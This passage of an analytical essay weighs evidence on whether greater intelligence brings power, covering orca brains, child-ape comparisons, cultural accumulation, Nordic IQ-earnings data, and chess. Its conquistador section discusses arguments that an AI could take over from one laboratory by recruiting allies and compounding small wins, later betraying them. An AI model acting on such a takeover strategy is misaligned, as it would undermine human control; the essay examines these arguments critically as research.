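Part of the case rests on intelligence ratings that Skade and a friend gave several species by their own judgement, which rose with the number of cortical neurons. The ratings left out humans, who would have been far above the trend, so even on this evidence something other than neuron number matters a great deal. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* considers the link between neuron number and cognitive performance ambiguous even among primates.

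Skade also points out that an orca consumes about 50 times as much energy as a human, so it can more easily support a large brain. This makes a large orca brain less surprising, but also less impressive. Each neuron used a larger share of a human's energy, so, as Skade acknowledges, evolution had more reason to make human neurons efficient.

One critic replied with a calculation based on differences among people. Human brain size has a standard deviation of about 12%, so doubling a brain is a change of

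ln 2 / ln 1.12 ≈ 6 standard deviations.

Brain size and IQ have a correlation of about 0.3, so a brain 6 standard deviations larger would add 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 standard deviations of IQ, or 27 points. The critic thinks even this is probably too high, because the correlation may not be entirely causal. The critic's own guess is 1.2 standard deviations, minus something for any advantage humans have in how their brains work.

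Skade answered that an orca's brain is 4.7 times as heavy as a human's, not twice as heavy. The choice of measure matters more than either side's other assumptions. The following results use 1.8 standard deviations per doubling, before any allowance for organisation.

| Measure | Orca | Human | Implied difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain mass | 6.1 kg | 1.3 kg | +4.0 standard deviations |
| Cortical neurons, stereology | 43 billion | 21 billion | +1.9 |
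| Cortical neurons, dissolving method | 4.7 billion (predicted) | 16.3 billion | −3.2 |

Skade's better reply is that differences within a species may understate those between species. Evolution has adapted the human brain to work at about its usual size, so an unusually large one may be slightly less well adapted, whereas a species that has long had large brains has had time to adjust. Skade later conceded that this effect may be small. But Skade also objects that the critic's rule puts chimpanzees much too close to people, only 4.4 standard deviations below them, even with a generous allowance for better human algorithms. The calculation is a good reason not to expect a doubling of neurons to produce a genius, but we can't use it to work out how intelligent an orca is.

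### What training could settle

Skade proposed teaching orcas an artificial language, using pictures and objects to show what each symbol means. This would avoid having to decode the orcas' own calls, which nobody has managed. Once the orcas had learned the symbols, researchers could set them problems that need no hands, such as completing an unfamiliar pattern. The trainers must not know the right answers, or they might unintentionally cue the orcas.

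If orcas solved new abstract problems that no ape can solve, the first explanation would be much less likely, and it would be much more likely that whales lack power because they lack hands, language or culture. A failure would be much less informative. Captive orcas seem to learn tricks slightly more slowly than bottlenose dolphins, but they are also less willing to take part. Captivity may have stunted their development, or they may have started learning too late, as some severely neglected children never fully acquire language.

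Suppose we give a 20% chance to orcas having human-level potential, and think that even then a first attempt at training would succeed only 30% of the time. If it fails, the probability becomes

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%.

One failure should hardly change our minds, though repeated failures with young, willing animals and different methods would add up.

Even if training orcas succeeded, that wouldn't show that their number of neurons was responsible. To test that, researchers would need to give the same training to bottlenose dolphins, whose brains are about a quarter as heavy, and see whether the orcas got further. Success also wouldn't show how much power an able orca could gain. Researchers could study that separately by giving trained orcas machines to operate with their snouts and seeing whether the orcas found uses for the machines that nobody had taught them.

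## Do humans surpass apes by individual thinking or by shared knowledge?

Humans have perhaps twice as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees, which seems too small a difference to explain why only humans build cities. Human brains may get much more out of each neuron, or people may owe most of their advantage to what they learn from one another. Comparing adult humans with apes can't separate these explanations, because the adults have had decades of language, tools and teaching. Young children have had much less of all three, so psychologists compare them with apes.

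### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution after a demonstration. If humans just have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about as much on both kinds of task. If humans evolved special skills for learning from others, the children should have led mainly on the social tasks, even before starting school.

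| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Finding food from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching food with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The averages fit the second prediction, but the children and chimpanzees were less equal on physical tasks than the averages suggest. The children did better at working out causes, and the chimpanzees made up for this on the stick task, which had only one trial. On the other nine physical tasks, the children averaged 73% and the chimpanzees 68%. Lucky guesses also make differences look smaller, and they were possible in most of the physical tasks. An animal that knows the right cup 40% of the time and otherwise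 guesses between two cups scores 70%, while one that knows it 60% of the time scores 80%.

The gap in social scores depends heavily on copying, which had three trials but counts for a third of the score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may be specialised for understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

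De Waal, Boesch and Horner (2008) argue in *Comparing Social Skills of Children and Apes* that the tests put apes at a disadvantage. The children sat with a parent, heard spoken instructions and were tested by their own species, while the apes were alone, separated by a barrier from a human tester. Herrmann's team replied that most of these differences should have lowered the apes' scores on the physical tasks too. The one study that had compared human and ape demonstrators found no difference, and the children were shyer with strangers than the apes were.

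The team also explained that apes often prefer to solve a problem in their own way, while children follow the method they have seen, so the apes' 10% may partly measure how willing they are to copy. That willingness could matter a great deal, because people who copy a method exactly can preserve it without understanding why it works.

Apes that score low on copying may still have culture. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* describes a longstanding complaint that researchers demand proof of special learning mechanisms before they credit apes with culture, but assume these mechanisms in people.

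Upbringing is harder to rule out. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) examined nine such comparisons, including Herrmann's, and found that none had matched the apes and children on surroundings, preparation, recruitment and procedure. In an earlier experiment on pointing, the apes as a group did worse than the children, but the two apes raised in human surroundings did about as well as the children. Tomasello and Call (2008), who defend such comparisons, also report some evidence that human-raised apes have more cognitive skills than wild ones.

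Upbringing doesn't seem to explain all of the difference between apes and humans, though. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a bonobo and a child who both began training with a keyboard of symbols at three months old. During nine months of testing at about age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 morphemes (words or meaningful parts of words), while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. This is only one pair, but it is the kind of comparison Leavens and colleagues want.

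The rough equality between children and apes on physical problems also disappears quickly. *Differences in the early cognitive development of children and great apes* (Wobber, Herrmann and colleagues, 2014) found it at age two, but by age four the children had moved ahead and the apes had not improved. The children's lead on social problems had also grown. By four, children have had two more years of conversation, but their memory and attention have also developed, so either shared knowledge or better individual thinking could explain the result.

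The tests may also be too crude to rank species. *The lemur baseline* reports that three lemur species did as well as apes on the social tasks, although an orangutan's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. Either brain size has little to do with social understanding in primates, or the tasks fail to measure most of what apes understand about each other. In both cases, the children's lead in copying remains almost as striking.

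### What groups know

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people succeed mainly because they inherit knowledge that no individual could work out in a lifetime. CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, summarises his view as saying that individual intelligence is "rather over-rated". Humans have spread across the globe in the last 60,000 years and now have a wider range than any other land species. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, attribute this to social learning rather than to brainpower, which is often given as the explanation.

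Supporters of the shared-knowledge view draw their best-known evidence from stranded explorers. Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the expedition for two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Boyd notes in *Culture* that the Central Inuit have raised children in the same region for at least 700 years. They knew how to hunt seals, find fresh water and heat snow houses with seal-oil lamps. *The cultural evolution of technology* treats such disasters as an experiment that European explorers have repeated many times.

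An Australian case from 1861 comes closer to a controlled comparison. The explorers Burke, Wills and King ran short of food and lived on the seeds of the nardoo plant, which are toxic unless processed properly. Burke and Wills died. King survived because the Yantruwanta, an Aboriginal group, took him in for several months. His intelligence had stayed the same, but he now lived among people who knew how to find and prepare food.

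These cases are good evidence that a human brain isn't enough to survive in an unfamiliar place. They are weaker evidence about how much intelligence matters, because a chimpanzee living with the Yantruwanta would not have learned to process nardoo. The cases are also skewed towards disasters, since explorers who coped make less memorable examples. And 129 men in one place need far more food than a small hunting party.

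Tasmania provides a longer test. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia at the end of the last ice age. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) argues that over the next 8,000 years or so, Tasmanians lost valuable skills, which probably included making bone tools, cold-weather clothing, nets, barbed spears and boomerangs. Henrich thinks the island had too few people to maintain these skills.

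In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short by an amount α, but the results vary with a spread β, and occasionally someone surpasses the original. With N people, average skill changes in each generation by

β × (ln N + 0.577) − α.

The skill improves if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577), and otherwise it decays. If α is five times β, about 83 people are enough. If α is ten times β, because the skill is harder to copy, about 12,400 are needed. *Demography*, a chapter on models of cultural evolution, explains that the same small population can therefore get better at simple skills while losing complex ones.

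Researchers still dispute whether this happened in Tasmania. In 2016 a group of critics concluded that population size poorly explains the changes in complexity that archaeologists have found, in Tasmania or elsewhere. Defenders of the population explanation replied that the critics had ignored evidence linking population size to rates of innovation. Tasmanians may also have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them, not because they forgot how or failed to teach the skills.

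Laboratory experiments support the idea that having more people to learn from helps groups keep and build skills. In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues had groups of 2 to 16 people play a computer game in which they made simple arrowheads and complex fishing nets. Larger groups were more likely to keep the ability to make nets. In 2014 Michael Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues had people learn image editing in chains of ten "generations". Skill built up when each person could learn from five predecessors, but not when they had only one. The groups were tiny and the experiments short, so the results show that group size can matter, but not that it explains what happened in Tasmania.

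Individual ability also matters in Henrich's formula. A better learner loses less in copying, which means a smaller α. If α falls from ten times β to nine times β, the population needed to maintain the skill drops from about 12,400 to about 4,500. In this model, better brains that cut copying errors by 10% would therefore help as much as multiplying the population by 2.7.

### A larger capacity for information

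Cantlon and Piantadosi doubt that humans have a special ability for social learning, language or any other single kind of task. They attribute human uniqueness to a general increase in information capacity, which is how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts per unit of time.

Their evidence includes simple learning tasks with arbitrary objects, where an instinct for language or for inferring what others think should not help. In one task, the learner picks the odd one out of three objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees 2,208, children aged three to five 203, and six-year-olds 96. In another, people learned to tell sequences apart in 30 trials, while macaques took 400. Baboons needed three to five years to learn 3,500 to 5,000 pictures, whereas people can learn more than 2,500 in five hours.

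Cantlon and Piantadosi's account of a memory experiment casts doubt on the popular claim, repeated by Vinding, that chimpanzees have better working memory than humans. In the experiment, which is the one usually cited for the claim, numerals flash briefly on a screen. After a year of practice, the chimpanzees did about as well as people when shown five numerals, but when shown six, they scored 65% and people 80%.

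The large differences in learning speed probably overstate the difference in capacity. Children are used to adults setting them puzzles, and knowing the word "different" makes the odd-one-out task much easier. Cantlon and Piantadosi accept that instruction accounts for some of the children's speed. Their comparisons also have many of the problems that Leavens and colleagues describe.

The more original part of their argument is that a small increase in memory capacity could make a new kind of thought possible. Noticing that the pattern AB repeats requires holding four items in mind (A, B, A, B), so someone who can hold only three would miss it. An analogy such as "hand is to glove as foot is to sock" also has four parts. In their computer model, short sequences had no description shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Rules became useful once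 the learner's memory held more than four or five items.

They also cite a theorem that a computer whose memory grows too slowly with the length of its input can recognise only the simplest class of patterns. The theorem is weaker support, because a brain's memory doesn't grow with its input. A device with k bits of memory can distinguish 2^k different counts, so each extra bit doubles the length of the patterns it can check, with no sudden jump.

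The age at which children surpass apes is a problem for the theory. Cantlon and Piantadosi expect the important increase in children's capacity between about three and five, but the children Herrmann tested were already far better than apes at copying at two and a half. Cantlon and Piantadosi answer that social learning demands more capacity than learning on one's own, because the learner has to keep up with someone else. That may be right, but they acknowledge that researchers have rarely compared the two kinds of learning across species. It seems more likely that children are also more inclined to copy than apes are, which a general increase in capacity would not explain.

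### Steps that happen only once

If humans gained most of their power by starting to accumulate knowledge, further improvements to the brain might bring much less, because that step can happen only once. Vinding's argument about the step from zero to one rests on this idea. Yudkowsky examines it at length but rejects it.

He begins with the problem of how much of human achievement to attribute to the brain. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, have gone to the Moon, but there are also many more humans, and they communicate much better. The more of the difference we attribute to numbers or to writing, the less we can attribute to the brain. He compares this to an investor who knows the total return on a portfolio of stocks and bonds, and so knows that the better the stocks did, the worse the bonds must have done.

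He notes that these causes depend on each other. Chimpanzees who could transfer skills directly from brain to brain would probably still not understand linear algebra after a million years. The portfolio is therefore a poor comparison, because returns on stocks and bonds add up, whereas brains and shared knowledge are more like the length and width of a field. We can't say how much of the field's area comes from its width, but we can ask how much area a wider field would add.

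The amount of power that better communication could add depends on how far past the threshold humans are. Yudkowsky suggests that humanity could be 1% of the way past it rather than 99%. People can't copy a complete skill from one head to another, or duplicate Einstein a thousand times and let the copies share their thoughts, but AI systems might do both.

The first 1% of sharing might still be worth more than all the rest. He imagines a thousand people who share 1% of their thinking outdoing a hundred million who share nothing. But a thousand who share everything can't match a hundred million who share 1%. If output is proportional to the number of people, the first 1% must multiply each person's output more than 100,000-fold, and the remaining 99% must multiply it less than 100,000-fold. So even in an example designed to favour the one-time step of starting to share, the remaining gain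 could be 10,000-fold.

A different model puts the largest gains at the end. Suppose that each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a share r of everything it knows. The total settles at

1 / (1 − r).

If each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on 50% of what it knows, the total levels off at two units. Passing on 90% gives ten, and 99% gives a hundred. If nothing is lost, the total keeps growing. Real societies don't discover a fixed amount per generation, but the example shows that knowing a threshold has been passed tells us little about how much remains to be gained. It also suggests that machines able to copy knowledge perfectly could have a large advantage even if each were no more intelligent than a person.

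Yudkowsky also argues from history that if speech and writing had already brought most of the gains from communication, the printing press should have made little difference, but the Industrial Revolution followed it. The example gives his argument some support, though it is hard to say how much printing contributed to the Industrial Revolution.

The other candidate for a one-time step is generality. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" holds that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so superintelligence can't exist. Similarly, in computer science, a universal Turing machine is a simple device that can run any other computer's program, given enough time and memory. If a person can follow its rules with pencil and paper, it may seem that no machine could have a thought that a human couldn't.

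Yudkowsky finds this much less convincing than the argument about communication. In his example of someone simulating von Neumann by hand, the ideas would be in the pattern on the paper, not in the person's head. He says an immortal mouse could in principle carry out the same procedure, but nobody would call it as intelligent as a human. The simulation would also be absurdly slow. If one second of von Neumann's thinking took 10^15 steps (a rough guess), a person doing one step per second would need about 32 million years to reproduce it.

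People's ability to follow explanations is a better argument for human generality than their ability to simulate a computer, because a good teacher can break a hard idea into parts and name each one. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe how words and writing extend human capacity in this way, but they also emphasise the limits of that capacity. Most people struggle with a sentence like "The boy the dog the cat chased bit cried", although it has only three nouns and three verbs. Working through the sentence on paper helps, but paper may not help with an idea that makes sense only if someone holds dozens of parts in mind at once. A mind with more capacity might find such an idea easy.

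People can't list the technologies they are unable to imagine, so it is uncertain whether that extra cognitive reach would bring much power. But Yudkowsky names one clear step beyond the human level, a mind that could rewrite its own code to represent whatever problem it faced.

### Smaller brains in more powerful societies

If shared knowledge can substitute for individual ability, brains might even shrink as societies become more capable. *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size* (DeSilva and colleagues, 2021) argues that this has happened. The study analysed 985 skulls of apes, extinct human relatives and modern humans to find when the trend in brain size changed. It found that the increase in brain size sped up about 2.1 million years ago and slowed about 1.5 million years ago, and that brains began to shrink about 3,000 years ago.

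Human brain volume fell by an estimated 11% over 3,000 years, though anything from about 3% to 19% would fit the data. The estimate comes from a rate of −17.16 (standard error 6.69) in log₁₀(volume) per million years. One suggested explanation is that people came to rely more on written records and group decisions, which reduced the need for individual brainpower. Smaller bodies would explain only about 22 millilitres of the loss.

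In 2022 Brian Villmoare and Mark Grabowski reanalysed the data and found no such reduction. They objected that more than half of the skulls came from the last hundred years, and only 23 from the period that mattered most. These 23 came from places as far apart as England, China and Mali, where complex societies arose at different times. DeSilva's team has since defended the claim that brains shrank, but treats the date as unsettled. A reduction 3,000 years ago seems doubtful because the evidence for that date rests on so few skulls.

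The argument about power hardly depends on whether brains shrank. If they shrank by 11%, the weak correlation between brain size and IQ would imply a loss of only about four or five points. If they didn't, people went from bronze tools to nuclear reactors with brains of the same size. Either way, nearly all the gain in power over those 3,000 years must have come from something other than larger brains, and accumulated knowledge is the obvious candidate.

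That conclusion applies to differences between human societies, where everyone can learn from everyone else, but not to the difference between humans and chimpanzees, because chimpanzees can't learn most of what humans know. Culture explains how humans got from stone tools to reactors, and humans' better brains help explain why chimpanzees didn't do the same. Cantlon and Piantadosi think an increasingly demanding culture favoured greater cognitive capacity, which in turn allowed more culture, so their account of human origins is largely compatible with Henrich's.

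They differ more about what extra mental ability would achieve for people with nobody to learn from. If Franklin's men had been able to hold twice as much in mind, Henrich's account suggests that most would still have died, because Inuit techniques took many generations to develop. On Cantlon and Piantadosi's account, the men would have had a better chance, since they might have noticed patterns in the ice and the behaviour of seals that ordinary sailors missed. But two winters is little time to invent an entire way of life, even for unusually fast learners.

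## Do more able people and societies gain more control?

People who grow up in the same country can draw on much the same accumulated knowledge, so comparing them helps show what individual ability adds. Chollet thinks it adds little. He argues that if the brain determined what people can do, those with extremely high IQs would solve problems that everyone else thought unsolvable and "would take over the world".

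Records from the Nordic countries are unusually good for testing this argument. For decades the armed forces there gave most young men an intelligence test, usually at about 18, and researchers have matched the scores with tax and company records. The men took the test before their careers began, so later success can't have raised their scores.

### Test scores, pay and office

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the cognitive ability scores and later pay of 59,000 Swedish men. Average scores rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, equivalent to an IQ of 115. The best-paid 1% scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay. The researchers pointed to family resources or luck to explain extreme success (Fortune, 2023). Prestige followed a similar pattern,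 and ability didn't explain why some top occupations, such as judge or professor, have more prestige than others (Linköping University, 2023).

The levelling-off may be specific to Sweden. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, found that in Finland average ability rises faster towards the top. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings had an average cognitive score at about the 60th percentile, compared with the 68th for men at the 90th percentile of earnings and the 80th for the best-paid 1%. Terviö couldn't explain the difference from Sweden. One possible reason is that the Finnish figures include income from people's own businesses, while the Swedish ones cover wages.

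In *IQ matters more at the very top*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen (2024) quotes a study by Terviö, Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg of more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway. The best-paid 1% scored one standard deviation above men with median earnings. Some high scorers earned very little, but hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners.

A simple calculation shows what a lead of one standard deviation implies. If ability and earnings both followed a bell curve and had a correlation of r, then

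average ability of the best-paid 1% = 2.67 × r standard deviations above the mean.

A lead of one standard deviation therefore means the correlation between ability and earnings, r, is about 0.37. The most intelligent man in a million is about 4.75 standard deviations above the mean in ability, but his expected earnings would be only about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean (0.37 × 4.75), or around the 96th percentile. By the same calculation, the best-paid man in a million would have an expected IQ of about 126. The real relation isn't a straight line, so these figures are rough, but they show that we'd expect Chollet's observation even if every extra IQ point helps. Someone at the very top of a large population usually has several advantages to an unusual degree, and intelligence is only one of them.

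Pay is a poor measure of practical power, and people who run companies or governments control what others do more directly. *Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer) studied 1.3 million Swedish men, 26,000 of whom became chief executives. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used the same military tests to study Swedish politicians.

| Swedish men | Cognitive ability | Equivalent IQ |
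|---|---|---|
| Chief executives of small companies | about 0.5 standard deviations above average | 108 |
| Mayors | 0.68 above | 110 |
| Members of parliament | 0.84 above | 113 |
| Median chief executive of a large company | top 17% | 114 |

Average ability rises with rank, but not to extraordinary levels. Men in the top 4% of the population in cognitive ability were about four times as likely as the average man to become chief executive of a large company, but they held only 17% of those jobs. More power also does not always go with more ability. Swedes commonly regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, but mayors score slightly lower, and doctors score higher than both.

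### What else predicts success

Personality mattered more than intelligence in these careers. Besides giving Swedish conscripts a written test, the military had psychologists interview them and rate qualities such as persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility. Adams and colleagues estimated weights of 58% for this rating, 31% for cognitive ability and 12% for height in predicting who became a chief executive. On those weights, an extra centimetre of height was equivalent to about 0.9 IQ points.

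The three traits together explain only part of who becomes chief executive of a large company. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the traits than the median large-company chief executive. Some of them became doctors or academics, but those who went into lower-level management outnumbered the large-company chief executives by more than 100 to one. The traits explain even less of the pay gap. Large-company chief executives earned about 12 times as much as ordinary workers, and still 9.7 times as much after Adams and colleagues adjusted for the traits.

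Family is another advantage. Chief executives who had founded or inherited their family companies scored about half a standard deviation lower in cognitive ability than the chief executives of other companies. Pay also depends on industry. Böhm reports in *Since You're So Rich, You Must* that pay in Swedish finance rose greatly without any sign that the people working there had become more talented. Schooling also matters. Falch and Sandgren report in *The effect of early cognitive ability on earnings over the life-cycle* that most of the effect of ability at age ten on earnings came through education. A clever child with no access to schooling might therefore gain much less from that ability.

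However, family privilege doesn't fully explain the link between ability and office. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings, who came from the same homes. The politicians outscored their siblings on cognitive tests by 70% as much as they outscored the general population. Their fathers' incomes were also close to typical for the country.

The Swedish data use a nine-step scale whose top step includes everyone above an IQ of about 126. They can therefore show that more able men tend to rise, but not what happens to someone with an IQ of 160, and this limitation matters a great deal for Chollet's argument.

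People also compete for a limited number of well-paid jobs and public offices. If every Swede gained 15 IQ points, Sweden would have no more mayors, but it might have more inventions. Terviö cites a Finnish finding that about 7% of men with the highest score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Intelligence may therefore increase people's control over the physical world more than their control over one another.

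### A narrow range of brains

In his reply to Chollet, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky mainly argues that people are too similar for their differences to reveal much about a superintelligence. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times the normal size, and it didn't run 10,000 times as fast. He also couldn't have had complicated mental machinery that other people lack. If such machinery needed ten genes, each carried by half the population, only one person in 2^10, or about a thousand, would have all ten, so natural selection would have little chance to favour the combination. Complex adaptations therefore spread only when nearly everyone already has most of the parts.

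This is a strong argument against mutants with entirely new faculties, but it allows for differences of degree, such as a better memory, which can have large effects. Human brains are nearly all alike in design and differ little in size, yet human performance varies widely, as Vinding's chess ratings show. If performance brings power, the human range is more informative than Yudkowsky suggests. However, the human range sets no upper limit for other kinds of mind, as Yudkowsky's examples of chimpanzees and AlphaGo Zero show.

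Both sides cite von Neumann. Chollet's side presents him as someone with extraordinary ability who never came close to ruling the world. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, answers Chollet by listing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. All three solved problems that had defeated other people, but none of them took over anything, so the list meets half of Chollet's challenge.

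Yudkowsky uses von Neumann to make a point about evidence. He imagines a mind with a brain 100 times the size of von Neumann's that thinks a million times faster and excels at every human talent, not only mathematics. Such a mind might achieve an enormous amount in a world where von Neumann achieved exactly what he did in ours. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance of von Neumann's career if intelligence far above the human level brings great power) / (chance of that career if it doesn't).

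If both chances are about the same, the fraction is close to 1 and von Neumann's career should hardly change our minds. Someone who dismisses his career on these grounds as evidence against a powerful superintelligence can't then use his achievements as evidence for one.

His career does count against the idea that small gains in ability near the top of the human range bring overwhelming power with little other help. If they did, leading mathematicians would probably govern the world. Anyone who expects a superintelligence to be decisive therefore has to argue either that gains in ability bring more power beyond the human range than within it, or that its lead over humans will be large enough to be decisive even if each gain adds only modestly to its power. Speed and copying are the most plausible grounds for either claim, because no human genius could think at machine speed or be copied.

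The reply also assumes that intelligence can go far beyond the best human minds. Chollet doubts this because he thinks intelligence, like the roundness of a ball, has a limit. Towell, in *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, agrees with him that intelligence isn't a single quantity like height, but thinks his claim about a limit is mostly wrong.

### One champion against 50,000 voters

A group might overcome the limits of its members by combining their thinking. Yudkowsky's evidence that people do this badly is Kasparov's victory over the World Team, in a game that began on 21 June 1999. The two sides made one move a day, and the World Team chose its moves by vote after four players aged 14 to 19 had each recommended one (Marko and Haworth, 1999, *The Kasparov-World Match*). According to *Kasparov versus the World*, about 50,000 people from more than 75 countries voted during the game,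 and they could discuss their ideas in an online forum.

Microsoft, which hosted the game, pointed out that the team held out for 62 moves. Most of the voters would have lost to Kasparov much sooner on their own, so pooling their ideas did help. But the team depended heavily on one person. Richard Bean, who described the match on Slashdot, thought that 15-year-old Irina Krush put in far more effort than the other three coaches. *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) reports that Kasparov had apparently proposed using junior players as coaches. The game was therefore more like the world champion playing a very good young player with thousands of helpers than one brain playing thousands of equal ones.

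Voting explains part of the team's weakness. If 50,000 people choose between two moves, and each independently has a 51% chance of picking the better one, the majority will almost certainly be right, but if each has a 49% chance, it will almost certainly be wrong. Adding voters helps only when the typical voter is more likely than not to be right, and a stronger player can look for positions where that isn't the case. In the actual game, moves that experts considered obviously bad sometimes got as much as 10% of the vote. Discussion and expert advice can correct such errors, but only if voters know whose advice to follow.

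Chess is a poor model of politics because its rules remove most of the advantages of numbers. Both sides start with the same pieces, and the 50,000 people on the World Team get one move at a time, just as Kasparov does. In a war or an election, they could do 50,000 different things at once. They could also make more weapons, keep their plans secret or refuse to take part. With an extra queen at the start, the World Team would very probably have beaten Kasparov. The game shows that better thinking can beat a larger number of people when resources are equal, but it doesn't show how large a disadvantage in resources better thinking can overcome.

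### The Spanish conquests

In some historical conflicts the two sides had very unequal resources, as in the conquistadors' victories that Yudkowsky and Soares cite in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* gives the fullest version of their argument. Hernán Cortés attacked the Aztec empire in Mexico, and Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

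In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo uses the conquistadors' victories to argue that an AI starting in one laboratory could take over without first becoming stronger than the rest of the world combined. He thinks conquest depends largely on diplomacy, because when an invader wins a fight, some of the losers and onlookers join him and make him stronger in the next one.

The final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521 fits that description well. Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so the Spanish made up little more than 1% of his army at most. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. Both armies were huge, and a small group of foreigners had managed to lead one of them.

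The allies had their own reasons for fighting. A commenter on Kokotajlo's talk, citing *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* by the historian Matthew Restall, says that indigenous peoples were hostile to one another and looked for partners against whichever local power was strongest. The people of Tlaxcala, who sheltered Cortés, were already thinking of rebelling against the Aztecs and may have seen themselves as using the Spanish rather than serving them. The commenter adds that the Spanish left most local power structures in place at first and took a very long time to gain direct control.

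Historians and others also disagree about how large the conquistadors' technological advantage was. Kokotajlo points out that their guns took two minutes to reload, that they fought mostly with swords, and that many exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. They were nearly wiped out several times. But the Aztecs and Incas had no steel weapons and had never faced cavalry, and small groups of horsemen routed much larger forces. If that advantage was overwhelming, the conquests are weak evidence for what a small advantage can achieve.

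Kokotajlo doubts that equipment alone explains the Spanish conquests. He thinks 500 local warriors with Spanish weapons and training probably couldn't have conquered Mexico, although they would have known the country much better than the Spanish did. In his view, the Spanish were better strategists because they had more experience of meeting and subduing unfamiliar peoples. Pizarro, for example, could learn from Cortés, and both men seized the local ruler. The geographer Jared Diamond similarly argued that the Incas had no experience of an emperor being invited to a meeting and then kidnapped. One commenter objects that the Incas understood deception well, and that writing can't explain the difference because Pizarro was illiterate.

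Disease is the most serious alternative explanation. Smallpox killed people on all sides in Mexico, but it was new to the Aztecs and familiar to Europeans. Kokotajlo has argued that even if disease cut an empire's strength by 90%, the empire would still have been vastly stronger than the invaders. One critic replied that a society which loses most of its people also loses its commanders and its ability to organise, so its power can fall by much more than its population. This seems right, and it makes simply comparing numbers unreliable. Disease didn't help Afonso, so it can't explain his conquests. But he mostly took ports, where Portuguese ships and guns mattered most, and holding ports is much easier than ruling an inland empire.

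Successive victories can turn a small edge into a large one. Suppose that an invader doubles his strength with each victory and needs seven in a row, which would make him 128 times as strong. If he has an even chance of winning each fight, his chance of winning all seven is 1 in 128, but a 90% chance in each fight raises it to 48%. An advantage that makes him 1.8 times as likely to win each fight therefore makes him about 61 times as likely to win them all.

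This supports the claim that a modest lead can be enough, but it also makes the size of a conquest a poor measure of the conqueror's advantage. A commenter compares conquerors with billionaires, who aren't a million times cleverer or harder-working than other people but have stayed ahead in businesses that could grow to the size of the world economy. Similarly, Cortés gained an empire partly because one already existed for him to take over. Luck matters too. Asked about failed expeditions, Kokotajlo estimated that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered the Americas, found little and died, and said this nearly happened to Cortés and Pizarro.

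The conquests don't show how much practical advantage greater cognitive ability brings, because nobody knows of any difference in cognitive ability between the two sides. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the conquerors' brains weren't significantly different in size or design, and they see this as a reason to expect even more from machines whose minds do differ. But if the brains were the same, the Spanish advantage came from weapons, experience, immunity and allies. Weapons and experience are the kind of shared knowledge that Chollet and Henrich emphasise. A machine could conceivably gain similar advantages by thinking, but the conquests don't show how much thinking that would take.

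The Spanish conquest shows that an attacker can take a region without being stronger than everyone else there combined, if the others are divided. The Spanish needed enough strength to be worth joining and enough political skill to keep their allies until they had won. They later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region.

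## What AI systems show so far

AI systems are a better test of how much a difference in thinking ability matters than the conquest of Mexico, which can't show this because the Spanish and the Aztecs had the same kind of brain. By December 2026, AI systems were far ahead of people at some kinds of thinking and behind at some tasks that people find easy. We can compare their achievements on tasks that are nearly all thinking with their achievements on other tasks.

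### A mind without a body

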